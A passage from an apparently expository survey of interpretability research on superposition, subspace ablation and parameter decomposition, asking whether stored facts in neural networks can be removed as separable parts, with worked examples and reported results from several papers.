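A network also has to compute with the features it stores. To answer a question about France's capital, it needs a layer that detects when two features occur together: the subject is France, and the question is about capitals. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how a layer can detect far more such pairs of features than it has neurons.

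Suppose there are 1,000 input features, of which only two or three are on at once. They form 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair would need 499,500 neurons. The construction can manage with far fewer, say 10,000, if each neuron reads a random tenth of the features and computes

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{number of its features that are on} - 1)$$

About 100 neurons read both "France" and "capitals". When both features are on, all 100 fire and their average activation is 1. About ten of them also read "currencies", so when "France" and "currencies" are on instead, those ten fire and the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0. A threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two cases.

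An engineer could delete the pair "France and capitals" by zeroing its 100 neurons or by removing the direction that averages them. The table shows the approximate reading for three pairs after each kind of deletion, with both features of the tested pair on.

| Pair | After zeroing the 100 neurons | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| France and capitals | 0 | 0 |
| France and currencies | 0.90 | 0.99 |
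| Japan and currencies | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Either deletion is clean by itself, even though each neuron serves about 5,000 pairs, but the losses add up. Zeroing the neurons for about 70 unrelated pairs would silence half the layer and leave a typical surviving pair right at the threshold. By the $k/d$ rule, an engineer could remove roughly 5,000 directions before doing as much damage. So subspaces are much better units of removal than neurons here, although 5,000 is still only 1 percent of the pairs.

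Deleting a whole relation is easy. About 1,000 neurons receive "capitals" as an input, and zeroing them would remove every pair that involves capitals while lowering other readings to about 0.9. Zeroing the neurons that receive "currencies" would do the reverse. This randomly wired layer would therefore pass a test of double dissociation, with sets of neurons that overlap by a tenth. It would pass because the relation and the country arrive as separate inputs, so the relation is already separable before the layer processes them.

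The theorems behind the construction describe very large networks. Hänni and colleagues prove that if each feature has its own input, the number of neurons needed grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this factor alone is about 25 billion. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. A layer of $n$ neurons can store exponentially many features, but *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a network of that width and fixed depth can compute only about $n^2$ pairs if its weights must be able to produce any chosen list of them. MLPs therefore can't compute as many features as the residual stream can store.

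*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an earlier account of the construction, points out that small errors could build up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues solve this by inserting layers that round each reading back towards 0 or 1. These layers would repair the slight collateral damage from a removal, but they might also undo an incomplete removal by restoring a reading of 0.6 to 1.

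Another of their theorems shows that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights already contains a readable direction for every pair of features. An investigator could therefore find a direction for "France and capitals" in a network that had never learned any geography. Superposition also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general rather than on one example at a time.

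Whether training produces shared codes seems to depend on details such as the loss function. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim on networks with half as many neurons as functions to compute. Networks trained to minimise the squared error computed only half the functions. Those trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, computed all of them approximately. In these networks, each function used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. Zeroing one neuron would therefore weaken about a dozen functions but probably eliminate none.

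The effect of an ablation depends on how the network encodes its knowledge. Suppose a network must accept eight full names, including Miles Davis and Cat Stevens, and reject mixtures such as Miles Stevens. One design uses six neurons, each with a list of four names. Each name is on a different set of three lists, and a neuron fires only if the first name and the last name are both on its list. A correct name activates three neurons and a mixture activates at most two, so the network accepts any input whose total is above 2.5. Zeroing one neuron makes the network reject the four correct names on that neuron's list. Cutting a single weight, which carries "Miles" to one of the three neurons that list Miles Davis, would make it reject only Miles Davis.

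Another design needs only two neurons. It gives every first name a different score and the matching last name the opposite score, so the total is zero for correct names. One neuron fires if the total is positive and the other fires if it is negative, and activity in either makes the network reject the name. Zeroing one of these neurons deletes no names but makes the network accept half of the mixtures. A correct name activates neither neuron, so an engineer would have to change the weights to delete it. In 2026, researchers trained a six-neuron network on the names of eight athletes, and it combined the two methods.

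### Rotations and slanted maps

Saha and colleagues searched trained networks for separable subspaces with three kinds of map, each more flexible than the last. A permutation only sorts neurons into groups. An orthogonal map can also rotate the activation space, which is enough to separate capitals from languages in the two-neuron example. An invertible linear map can stretch and slant the space as well, within a set limit. After applying a map, they divided the coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block. They could then set one block to zero, reverse the map and let the network continue running.

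When two directions are not at right angles, a slanted removal of one can fully preserve the readout of the other. If they are 60 degrees apart, ordinary removal would reduce that readout by 25 percent. Slanting can't preserve all the other directions in superposition, because a linear map can separate at most as many directions as there are dimensions, and superposition has more. In the triangle, a slanted removal of $u$ that fully preserved $v$ would reduce the readout of $w$ to 50 percent.

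The clearest results come from recurrent networks, which process an input one step at a time. Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 neurons on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They then tried to separate a task that requires a response in the opposite direction to a stimulus from one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Their double dissociation index is

$$\min(\text{drops on the intended tasks}) - \max(\text{drops on the other tasks})$$

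or zero if the result is negative. The drops are losses of accuracy on fresh trials, as a fraction of all trials, so the index rests on ablation.

In networks with the tanh activation function, which squashes each neuron's output to between −1 and 1, the index was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 for rotations and 0.47 for invertible linear maps. A more thorough search for groups of neurons reached only 0.08. Earlier researchers had looked at the neurons of tanh networks and concluded that these networks had no modular structure. In networks with softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, the same three scores were 0.59, 0.73 and 0.70. Both kinds of network had learned the same tasks, but the activation function changed whether their separable parts matched groups of neurons.

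In another experiment, networks received a noisy stimulus with both motion and colour, and a signal specifying which to report. Linear maps separated the two functions, but neurons and rotations did not, as these average accuracies (in percent) show.

| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Without the motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Without the colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
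| Without the residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The index here is only about 0.28, but it could hardly exceed 0.37 because guessing would score 50 percent. The last row shows that the residual contains something both tasks need, so the network is more than two modules side by side.

A flexible map might create a dissociation that was not in the network, as happened with some of the mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied. Saha and colleagues checked for this in several ways. On the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 for maps fitted to the real answers. The method also scored low, as it should have, when one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added. The best score there was 0.052 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks.

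They also found the single directions that best predicted the strength of the motion and the colour. These directions explained about 77 percent of the variation, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so an investigator who relied on a probe would have removed the wrong thing.

The evidence is much weaker for language models. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They fitted the maps to pairs of sentences that shared either their meaning or their grammatical form, then tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared the corresponding property. One score compares how well the two subspaces retrieve sentences with the same grammatical form, where 0 means no difference and 1 means a complete advantage for the grammar subspace. For GPT-2 XL, this score was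 0.00 with permutations, 0.85 with rotations and 0.95 with linear maps. The equivalent scores for meaning were 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79.

The paper's abstract reports that grammar and meaning dissociate "under subspace ablation", but these tests measure retrieval. Saha and colleagues never removed a subspace and checked what the language model could still do, and they list such a behavioural test as future work. Their results on content and style in vision models have the same limitation. Good retrieval, like a successful probe, shows only that an external method can separate the information.

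### Subspaces for independent factors

Saha and colleagues had to search for their subspaces, whereas Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, predicted when a transformer should form them. Suppose two hidden machines, each with three possible states, produce the text. A model that tracks all nine combinations of states needs eight numbers, because the nine probabilities add up to 1. If the tokens so far give no information about how the machines' states are related, the model can track each machine separately with two numbers, four in all. It loses no information, because multiplying the machines' separate probabilities gives the probability of each combination.

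Shai and colleagues generated text from five hidden machines and gave each of the 432 combinations of their outputs its own token, with a label that didn't show its five parts. A joint representation, which tracks all combinations, would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the machines separately would take ten. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in a small transformer's residual stream. The joint representation would have needed 135 to capture as much. Larger models with ample room for the joint representation also learned the compact one.

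The experimenters found each machine's subspace by varying its outputs while holding the other four machines' outputs fixed. The subspaces needed a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately and 12 when measured together, so they shared very little. Their two main dimensions became nearly perpendicular during training. The division already appeared in the embedding matrix, before any attention head or MLP.

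A transformer can learn separate representations even of machines that depend on one another, as it did in one experiment where each machine's behaviour depended on the outputs of the machines before it in a chain. This depends on whether the machines' states are independent given the tokens. They are independent in the chain because the tokens reveal the outputs through which one machine influences another.

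Noise breaks this condition. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens at random, so that a token was informative either about all five machines or about none, and the input didn't indicate which. Uncertainty about one machine became linked to uncertainty about the others, so tracking the machines separately lost information. The transformers still started with about ten dimensions, which they reached within a few hundred training steps. With 20 percent noise they stayed close to that number. With more noise they gradually added dimensions, which improved their predictions. The tendency toward separate subspaces is therefore strong early in training, but a model can move away from it when tracking the links improves its predictions.

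This evidence is entirely geometric, since Shai and colleagues measured the subspaces without removing any. Removing one would probably work well when the machines are independent. A token's probability is then the product of five probabilities, one per machine, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Erasing one machine's subspace could spoil that machine's term and leave the other four intact, but later layers might still mix the subspaces in ways that the geometry doesn't reveal.

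Relations and subjects differ from these machines in two ways. First, all five machines are active at every token, and features that are always active also get their own dimensions in the toy models of superposition. A particular relation or country matters in only a tiny share of text, and such rare features overlap in the toy models. Second, the machines contribute separately to the prediction, whereas "Paris" depends on France and "capital of" together. A transformer might keep the country and the relation in perpendicular subspaces until some layer combines them. Erasing the relation's subspace before that layer would then block access to the capitals without deleting them.

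## Splitting the weights into components

Erasing a subspace changes a network's activations but not its weights. To delete stored knowledge, an engineer has to change the weights, which requires knowing what each part of them does. Parameter decomposition tries to find this out by writing the weights as a sum of components that each do one job.

### A matrix as a sum of pieces

The usual piece is an outer product $uv^\top$, like the terms of an associative memory. It reads one direction, $v$, and writes one direction, $u$, so mathematicians call it a rank-one matrix. A whole weight matrix is then

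$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

In the associative memory, each term is a fact by design. In a trained network, the investigator has only the total, and many different sums have the same total. Take a matrix that simply copies a vector with two entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

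Suppose the input is (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan. Computing the output for either country then takes only one piece of the first split, but both pieces of the second. The first split better describes how the network handles countries, but only because of the inputs it receives. If France and Japan always appeared together, as (1, 1), a single piece of the second split would be enough for every input, and the data would give no reason to separate the two countries.

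Parameter decomposition applies the same preference to whole networks. It looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. A matrix may be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the pieces can separate features in superposition.

### From attribution to adversaries

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the approach with the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism for this fact might be spread across many neurons and layers, but it would still be a single vector in the space of all the weights. Removing that vector should change the output only on prompts about the sky.

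Attribution-based decomposition used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. It then ran the network with only the few components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the original output. This recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. But each component was as large as the whole network, researchers had to choose in advance how many components an input should need, and gradients often estimate contributions poorly.

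*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to rank-one pieces and actually removed them during training, instead of using gradients to estimate the effect of removal. Each training step works roughly as follows.

1. A small auxiliary network assigns each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for the current input.
2. The method draws a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 for each piece.
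3. It runs the network with $\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top$ in place of $W$ and compares the output with the original.
4. It adjusts the pieces and the auxiliary network to bring the two outputs closer, with a penalty on the total importance.

A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, but one with an importance of 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed, and the output should stay the same.

The output must stay correct whichever combination of unneeded pieces is switched off. Switching them all off at once would be simpler, but the method could then produce a separate piece for each training prompt that simply forced the right output for that prompt. Any network could then be made to look like a list of prompts and answers. Requiring every combination to work rules out these false lists, because when some of the other pieces stay on, their outputs mix in and spoil the answer.

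Under the same requirement, the two neurons whose effects on "Paris" cancel in multiple-choice questions both count as important, because removing either one alone changes the score.

Random draws seldom find the worst combination of removals, though. If only one on-off setting of 20 unneeded pieces breaks the output, a random draw has about a one in a million chance of finding it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that uses gradients to search for the most damaging permitted removals. The decomposition is then trained to withstand these as well as the random ones. This test is stricter because a decomposition that is right about typical removals but wrong about rare ones can no longer pass.

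### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used this method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices, but the decomposition used only 9,972. An average token needed 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the decomposition would miss any facts that the model stores there, as in geometric storage.

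The table shows how well the model predicted text with various pieces in place. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had performed equally well.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All the pieces, without the small remainder they fail to capture | 2.72 | 82 |
| Random partial removal of unneeded pieces | 2.84 | 27 |
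| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12 |

The last column shows that a model reduced to the components it supposedly needs predicts text only about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training, even though the losses look close. If the rest of training went partly into rare facts, the decomposition may work worst on the knowledge someone would want to remove.

The adversary can also still change the output substantially if it searches for long enough. The divergence between the original and altered outputs, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and above 25 after 160. Some sets of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore matter a great deal when they change together. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary could make even a good decomposition fail by adding up many tiny accidental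 interactions. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

### Pieces that cross attention heads

The pieces mostly spanned multiple attention heads. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both needed on more than 96 percent of tokens, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. The head that does this most strongly gives only about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. Deleting that head would therefore remove only part of the function, since other heads would still perform the rest, and would also remove whatever else the head does.

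The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, which makes heads attend to the last boundary in the text. The query piece therefore behaves a little like a "look back" operator, and the key pieces determine what it looks back at. Few people would include this operator in a description of what the model knows.

The pieces found for one pair of prompts come closer to an ordinary factored description. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues again searched with an adversary and found 150 pieces behind this prediction, and 160 behind "his" after "The prince lost". The two sets shared 95 pieces at the same positions, including a path from "lost" that favours a pronoun as the next word. A path that carries femaleness from "princess" to the next token was only in the princess's set. Removing the last piece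 on that path made "his" the top prediction.

The two prompts share the part that calls for a pronoun and differ in the part that sets its gender, as we'd expect from an operator with two operands. But the operands are asymmetric. The corresponding pieces for the prince also respond in female contexts, and the model seems to predict "his" by default. An engineer could therefore remove "female" here, but may not find an equally distinct piece for "male".

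In the same example, when the search only had to work with everything else switched off, six pieces seemed to be enough for "her". They gave it a probability of 0.895, higher than in the intact model. Once the adversary could turn other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her", but they can't suppress the pieces that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier work on small circuits has the same flaw.

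### Rewriting one piece by hand

Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, so an engineer can change what it does without retraining. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its output with a strong push towards the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

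The hand edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues also fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method. Fine-tuning on 10 examples did less damage to nearby tokens than the hand edit but more to text in general. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did less damage than the hand edit to both. They call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces.

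The edit also overwrites a piece rather than removing it. The paper lists six pieces in that matrix that respond to the beginnings of emoticons, and the edit changed only one. If that piece's effect is strong enough, it can outweigh the other five, just as an edit to one MLP can make a model output "Paris" while other layers still promote "Seattle". The edit shows that changing this piece is a good way to control emoticons, but not that deleting it would stop the model from producing them.

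### Mechanisms in use on every input

All of this assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues state, that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally. Otherwise, they argue, the network would not be modular and nobody could decompose it into separable units.

This claim is nearly true by definition for their own method, which never removes a piece that the current input needs. If every input needed every piece, any way of dividing the weights would pass the method's test. The claim seems too strong for networks in general. The network that adds modulo 113 uses all five of its frequencies on every sum, yet Nanda and colleagues could separate them because they worked from the mathematics of the task and did not need inputs that leave a frequency unused.

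A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a similar worry about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. One of the paper's researchers replied that the method can find a mechanism in constant use, such as the pair of pieces that attends to recent tokens. But the researcher conceded that it would be hard to separate circuits that always switch on together, or many circuits in one layer that are all in use at every position.

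The premise that each input needs only a few pieces is at least partly testable. The decomposition needed 2.1 percent of its pieces per token, when it could have needed most of them, although training rewarded low numbers and achieving them reduced the model's accuracy. The premise does not favour the factored description over the list. A network with one piece per fact would satisfy it very well, because hardly any prompt would need any given piece. Capitals and currencies are promising material because most text involves neither, so their pieces would rarely be needed. It is still unknown whether those pieces follow the rows, the columns or the single cells of the grid.

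### Two athletes

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) made an early attempt to find out with the stochastic method. It decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The sentences needed 96 pieces in total. In the first layer's MLP, two pieces were active only for Bryant (one for each part of the name) and one only for Woods. Suppressing one athlete's pieces made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other. With the Woods piece suppressed, the model could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete.

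Two sentences produce activations in only a small part of the available space, so decomposing on them leaves the components unconstrained in every other direction. Removing such a component might unpredictably change how the model processes other text. Christensen and Smith checked their edits on 100 other facts, but a general solution has to include other text in the decomposition itself.

### import numpy as np

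In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) trained the decomposition on two streams of text. One contains the prompts of interest, and the other is a sample of ordinary text from The Pile, the model's training data. Each matrix also gets a catch-all component, equal to what remains after subtracting the other components. On the chosen prompts, an adversary can remove the catch-all, so the other components must reproduce the model's output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all always stays on, and training penalizes any other component that the text still needs. Mechanisms that the chosen prompts never use therefore end up in the catch-all, which saves the effort of decomposing them.

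The main prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Numpy and pandas are Python packages that programmers nearly always abbreviate to "np" and "pd". In a factored description, "usual abbreviation of" is the operator and the two packages are its operands. A network factored this way should have some components used for both prompts and others used for only one. If the network stored two unconnected strings instead, no component would be used for both.

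In the four-layer model, the two prompts together needed 77 pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey matched these against separate decompositions for each prompt and found that 32 served both prompts, 18 served only numpy, 19 served only pandas and eight had no strong match. A second run from a different random start produced very similar pieces.

These numbers are not a count of the model's mechanisms, because with so little data the method can merge pieces that always act together. In the full decomposition of the same model, the same two prompts activate 1,708 pieces. For example, a piece that responds to Python code and another that responds to "as" would both fire at the last token of both prompts, so the method might combine them. A shared piece may therefore be a blend that a wider set of prompts would separate.

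They then found 248 pieces in a model with 12 blocks and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They removed each piece in turn and measured the effect on both prompts and on more than 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. The pieces again fell into three groups.

| Pieces that matter for | Effect on ordinary text |
|---|---|
| Numpy only | Very small |
| Pandas only | Very small |
| Both prompts | Sometimes large, as with pieces active at the start of every line |

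Removing the numpy pieces stopped the model from completing "np", and removing the pandas pieces stopped it from completing "pd". Predictions on other text hardly changed, with a divergence below 0.01. This pattern has the form of a double dissociation. When the decomposition was repeated without the stream of ordinary text, the pieces still reproduced both completions, but removing them badly damaged predictions on other text.

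The swap was a harder test because the pieces had not been trained for it. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried it on only two pairs of pieces in block 9, one pair in the attention layer's value matrix and the other in the MLP. Each pair had one piece for numpy and one for pandas. They exchanged what the two pieces write and left what they read unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code. Its predictions on most other text changed little (a divergence below 0.1), even where it predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

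As a test of separate operands, this is the cleanest removal in any language model so far. But because it covers only one relation and two packages, it doesn't show whether the numpy pieces represent the package (a column of the grid) or only its abbreviation (a single cell). The tiny side effects suggest a single cell, since a model that had lost numpy altogether should also do worse on other code that uses it. Such code is a very small part of ordinary text, though, so the measurements might have missed the damage. Testing a second relation, such as what each package is for, would settle this.

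The evidence for a separable operator is weaker. Some of the shared components also do general work, such as marking the start of a line. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the shared components individually but did not report the effect of removing the whole group. If the group is an operator for abbreviations, removing it should disrupt lines like "import tensorflow as tf" and leave the rest of the model's Python intact. Until somebody tries this, the group could be either a real operator or machinery that any line of code needs.

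They also call the example easy, because "import numpy as np" is a short sequence that the model has memorised word for word.

### Removing a language

Shared pieces were a clearer problem with a broader target. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and obtained 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces handled CSS fairly well, but its predictions on English and other programming languages collapsed. Deleting all of the pieces was not an option because the model also uses many of them for other text.

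Instead, the researchers looked for pieces that fire often on CSS and rarely elsewhere. Removing one of these made the model worse at CSS but did not affect its performance in other languages. One such piece responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, although a person would probably describe indentation as a single operation that both languages use. This piece resembles the components that Elhelo and colleagues found for one fact in one question format.

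Redundancy also complicates deletion. If two mechanisms do the same thing, a method that rewards using few pieces will keep one and leave the other in the catch-all. Removing every piece on the list could then leave a working backup there. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number by two independent routes, and the decomposition missed many of the pieces involved. They found no sign of this problem for numpy and pandas, but some preliminary signs for CSS.

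### Sorting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of a much larger model, OLMo 2 7B, much more coarsely. They wanted to separate weights used for many inputs from weights used for only a few.

Their measure is curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss rises as the weights move in some direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and 0 for 9,999 others. Its average curvature is 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of only 1 for every passage averages 1. High average curvature therefore suggests that the model uses a direction for many passages.

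To estimate it, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded what entered each MLP matrix and the gradients at its output. They found the main directions of the inputs, $v_j$ with strength $\mu_j$, and of the gradients, $u_i$ with strength $\lambda_i$. Every matrix can then be written as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

The approximate curvature of each rank-one piece is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The researchers edited two of the three MLP matrices in three late layers, keeping the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature and deleting the rest.

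Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9 percent of a set of passages from its training data. Afterward, it could recite 3.4 percent of them word for word. For famous quotations, which were not used to choose the edit, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. A rival method that learns from examples of what to forget left 60 percent of the quotations intact. The model kept some of its other abilities much better than others.

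| Task | Share of the original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics, including two-digit sums | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The loss in mathematics seemed to be in the arithmetic itself. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Addition doesn't require stored answers, yet it suffered more than factual recall did. This fits the view that language models add using many narrow rules of thumb. Merullo and colleagues point out that the deleted directions might instead hold a precise mechanism, such as the helix, that is rarely needed for ordinary text.

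The effect on factual recall varied by relation. Accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent. The relations that stayed accurate were roughly those whose subjects and objects often appear together in training text, and these also have good LREs. Common relations may therefore depend more on shared weights, and rare ones on something closer to separate entries for each fact.

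The table may exaggerate the division, because some tasks are more sensitive to small errors than others. If an edit left the model with a 95 percent chance of getting each token right, it would recite a 48-token passage correctly only 9 percent of the time. The same edit would affect answers to true-or-false logic questions much less. A looser recitation score, which accepts passages that are about three-quarters right, also fell to 8.8 percent, but it too can be sensitive to small errors, since one early mistake can throw off everything after it.

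Better evidence comes from the intact model. It used the low-curvature directions more for memorised text than for other text, and more for arithmetic than for logical reasoning. The tasks that used these directions more had also suffered more.

Even so, this is only half of a double dissociation. Deleting the high-curvature pieces would damage recitation too, since almost everything the model does depends on them. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, and Merullo and colleagues do not claim that it removed the memories permanently, since further training might bring them back.

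### Larger models and other objectives

The largest full decomposition so far covers 67 million parameters, several orders of magnitude fewer than the largest current models have. Targeted decomposition needs less computation, and the CSS decomposition took about 7 percent as much as the full one. The LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready to apply to models that people care about.

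Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied the adversarial method to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method. In one test, they gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and one text that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. In another, they removed the pieces that seemed most important for a feature and measured how selectively this changed that feature. A score of 1 means the change was no more selective than removing random pieces.

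| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, adversarial method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Odd one out, Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Precision of removal, adversarial method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of removal, Cao and colleagues' method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's pieces were close to meaningless by these measures. Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to the training signal, which travels back from the model's final output through every later layer. Their own method uses a local signal, training the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, and also ties each piece to a feature of the activations. Adding the local signal to the adversarial method improved its odd-one-out scores, but only to 0.25 and 0.24 on the larger models.

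Their method also found something like an operator in GPT-2 small. One attention head contains a piece for "a token that follows a name", where they had expected narrower pieces such as "a token that follows John". They take this to mean that the decomposition is not yet fine enough. But a factored description would have a single piece that works for any name, and splitting that piece further might replace an operator with a list of pieces for individual names.

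Cao and colleagues use an objective that drops the requirement that the output survive arbitrary removals of pieces. When they added this requirement to a close relative of their method, most of the scores got worse. The pieces that are easiest to interpret in large models therefore come from a method without this safeguard against inventing pieces the network doesn't have. If such a method returned one piece per fact, it would be hard to tell whether the network had stored the facts separately or the decomposition had separated them.

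## Training that produces separable parts

When a decomposition returns one piece per fact, it helps to know whether training was likely to build the network that way. In a network that follows a factored description, different operators use different parts, and each operator uses the same part wherever it applies. A network with only the first property could have one adder for word problems and another for equations. An engineer could remove either adder cleanly, but the network would still resemble a list, with a separate entry for addition in each type of problem.

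### Pressures for and against

Training lowers the loss, which depends only on the network's outputs. A network with separable parts has the same loss as one without them if their outputs are the same, so the loss doesn't directly favor separation. If separable parts form, it must be because they are easier to learn or take less capacity to store.

Training might produce separable parts because they can be reused. A part that does addition for every kind of problem also learns from every kind, so it needs fewer examples of each. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, add that keeping the weights for different functions separate prevents training on one function from damaging another. This should matter most when each text needs only a few of the model's skills. If the same weights stored capitals and currencies, training on any text about capitals would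 slightly disturb what the model had learned about currencies, and nothing in that text would correct the error.

Biologists have another explanation for separable parts, which Kashtan and Alon tested in 2005 on simulated networks. If the environment changes in one respect at a time, such as temperature, an organism with a separate part for keeping warm can adapt by changing only that part. The demands on a language model change in a somewhat similar way from one text to the next. But its overall goal stays the same, and each training step typically averages over many texts, so the model gains little from having parts that can be changed separately.

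Other pressures work against separation. Naming a country's capital and naming its language both require recognising the country, so two fully separate mechanisms would duplicate that work. A network with more features than dimensions has to store them in superposition, as overlapping directions. The loss also depends only on the final answer, so if one part of a calculation is right and another is wrong, training adjusts both.

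We can't tell from these arguments which pressures are stronger. The perpendicular subspaces in Shai and colleagues' transformers suggest some tendency towards separation, but that evidence is only geometric.

### Two copies of addition

To test both properties, Csordás and colleagues trained a network, froze it, and then trained a mask that kept or deleted each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights. A mask trained only on addition problems should keep the weights needed for addition.

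The first network added or multiplied two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. A feedforward network with only its addition weights tended to add the numbers when given multiplication problems. So the operations were partly separate, as the factored description suggests.

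The second network had to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each pair. It could have used one adder for both. The table shows the percentage accuracy after deleting all the weights that one of the additions needed. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Weights deleted | Feedforward: $a+b$ | Feedforward: $c+d$ | LSTM: $a+b$ | LSTM: $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
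| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Those for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Those for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is a very clean double dissociation between two uses of the same operator. The networks had learned addition twice. Taking the dissociation as evidence for a factored description would be wrong, because the parts follow the wiring of the inputs and outputs rather than the operations.

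Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse parts because reuse requires routing. To share an adder, the network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form, and ordinary weights can't easily move information without also transforming it. Transformers should find this easier, since attention moves information between positions and every position passes through the same MLPs. Even so, the separate masks that Elhelo and colleagues report for one fact in several question formats look rather like the two adders.

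Csordás and colleagues also tested a transformer on commands such as "jump twice", which it had to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained it on every kind of command, then trained masks on a subset that left out certain combinations. The masked network did badly on the missing combinations, although the intact network could handle them. They conclude that the network had weights for particular combinations instead of reusable rules. This seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from masks alone, because a mask that has to be small may discard part of a general rule if a cruder version is enough for the subset.

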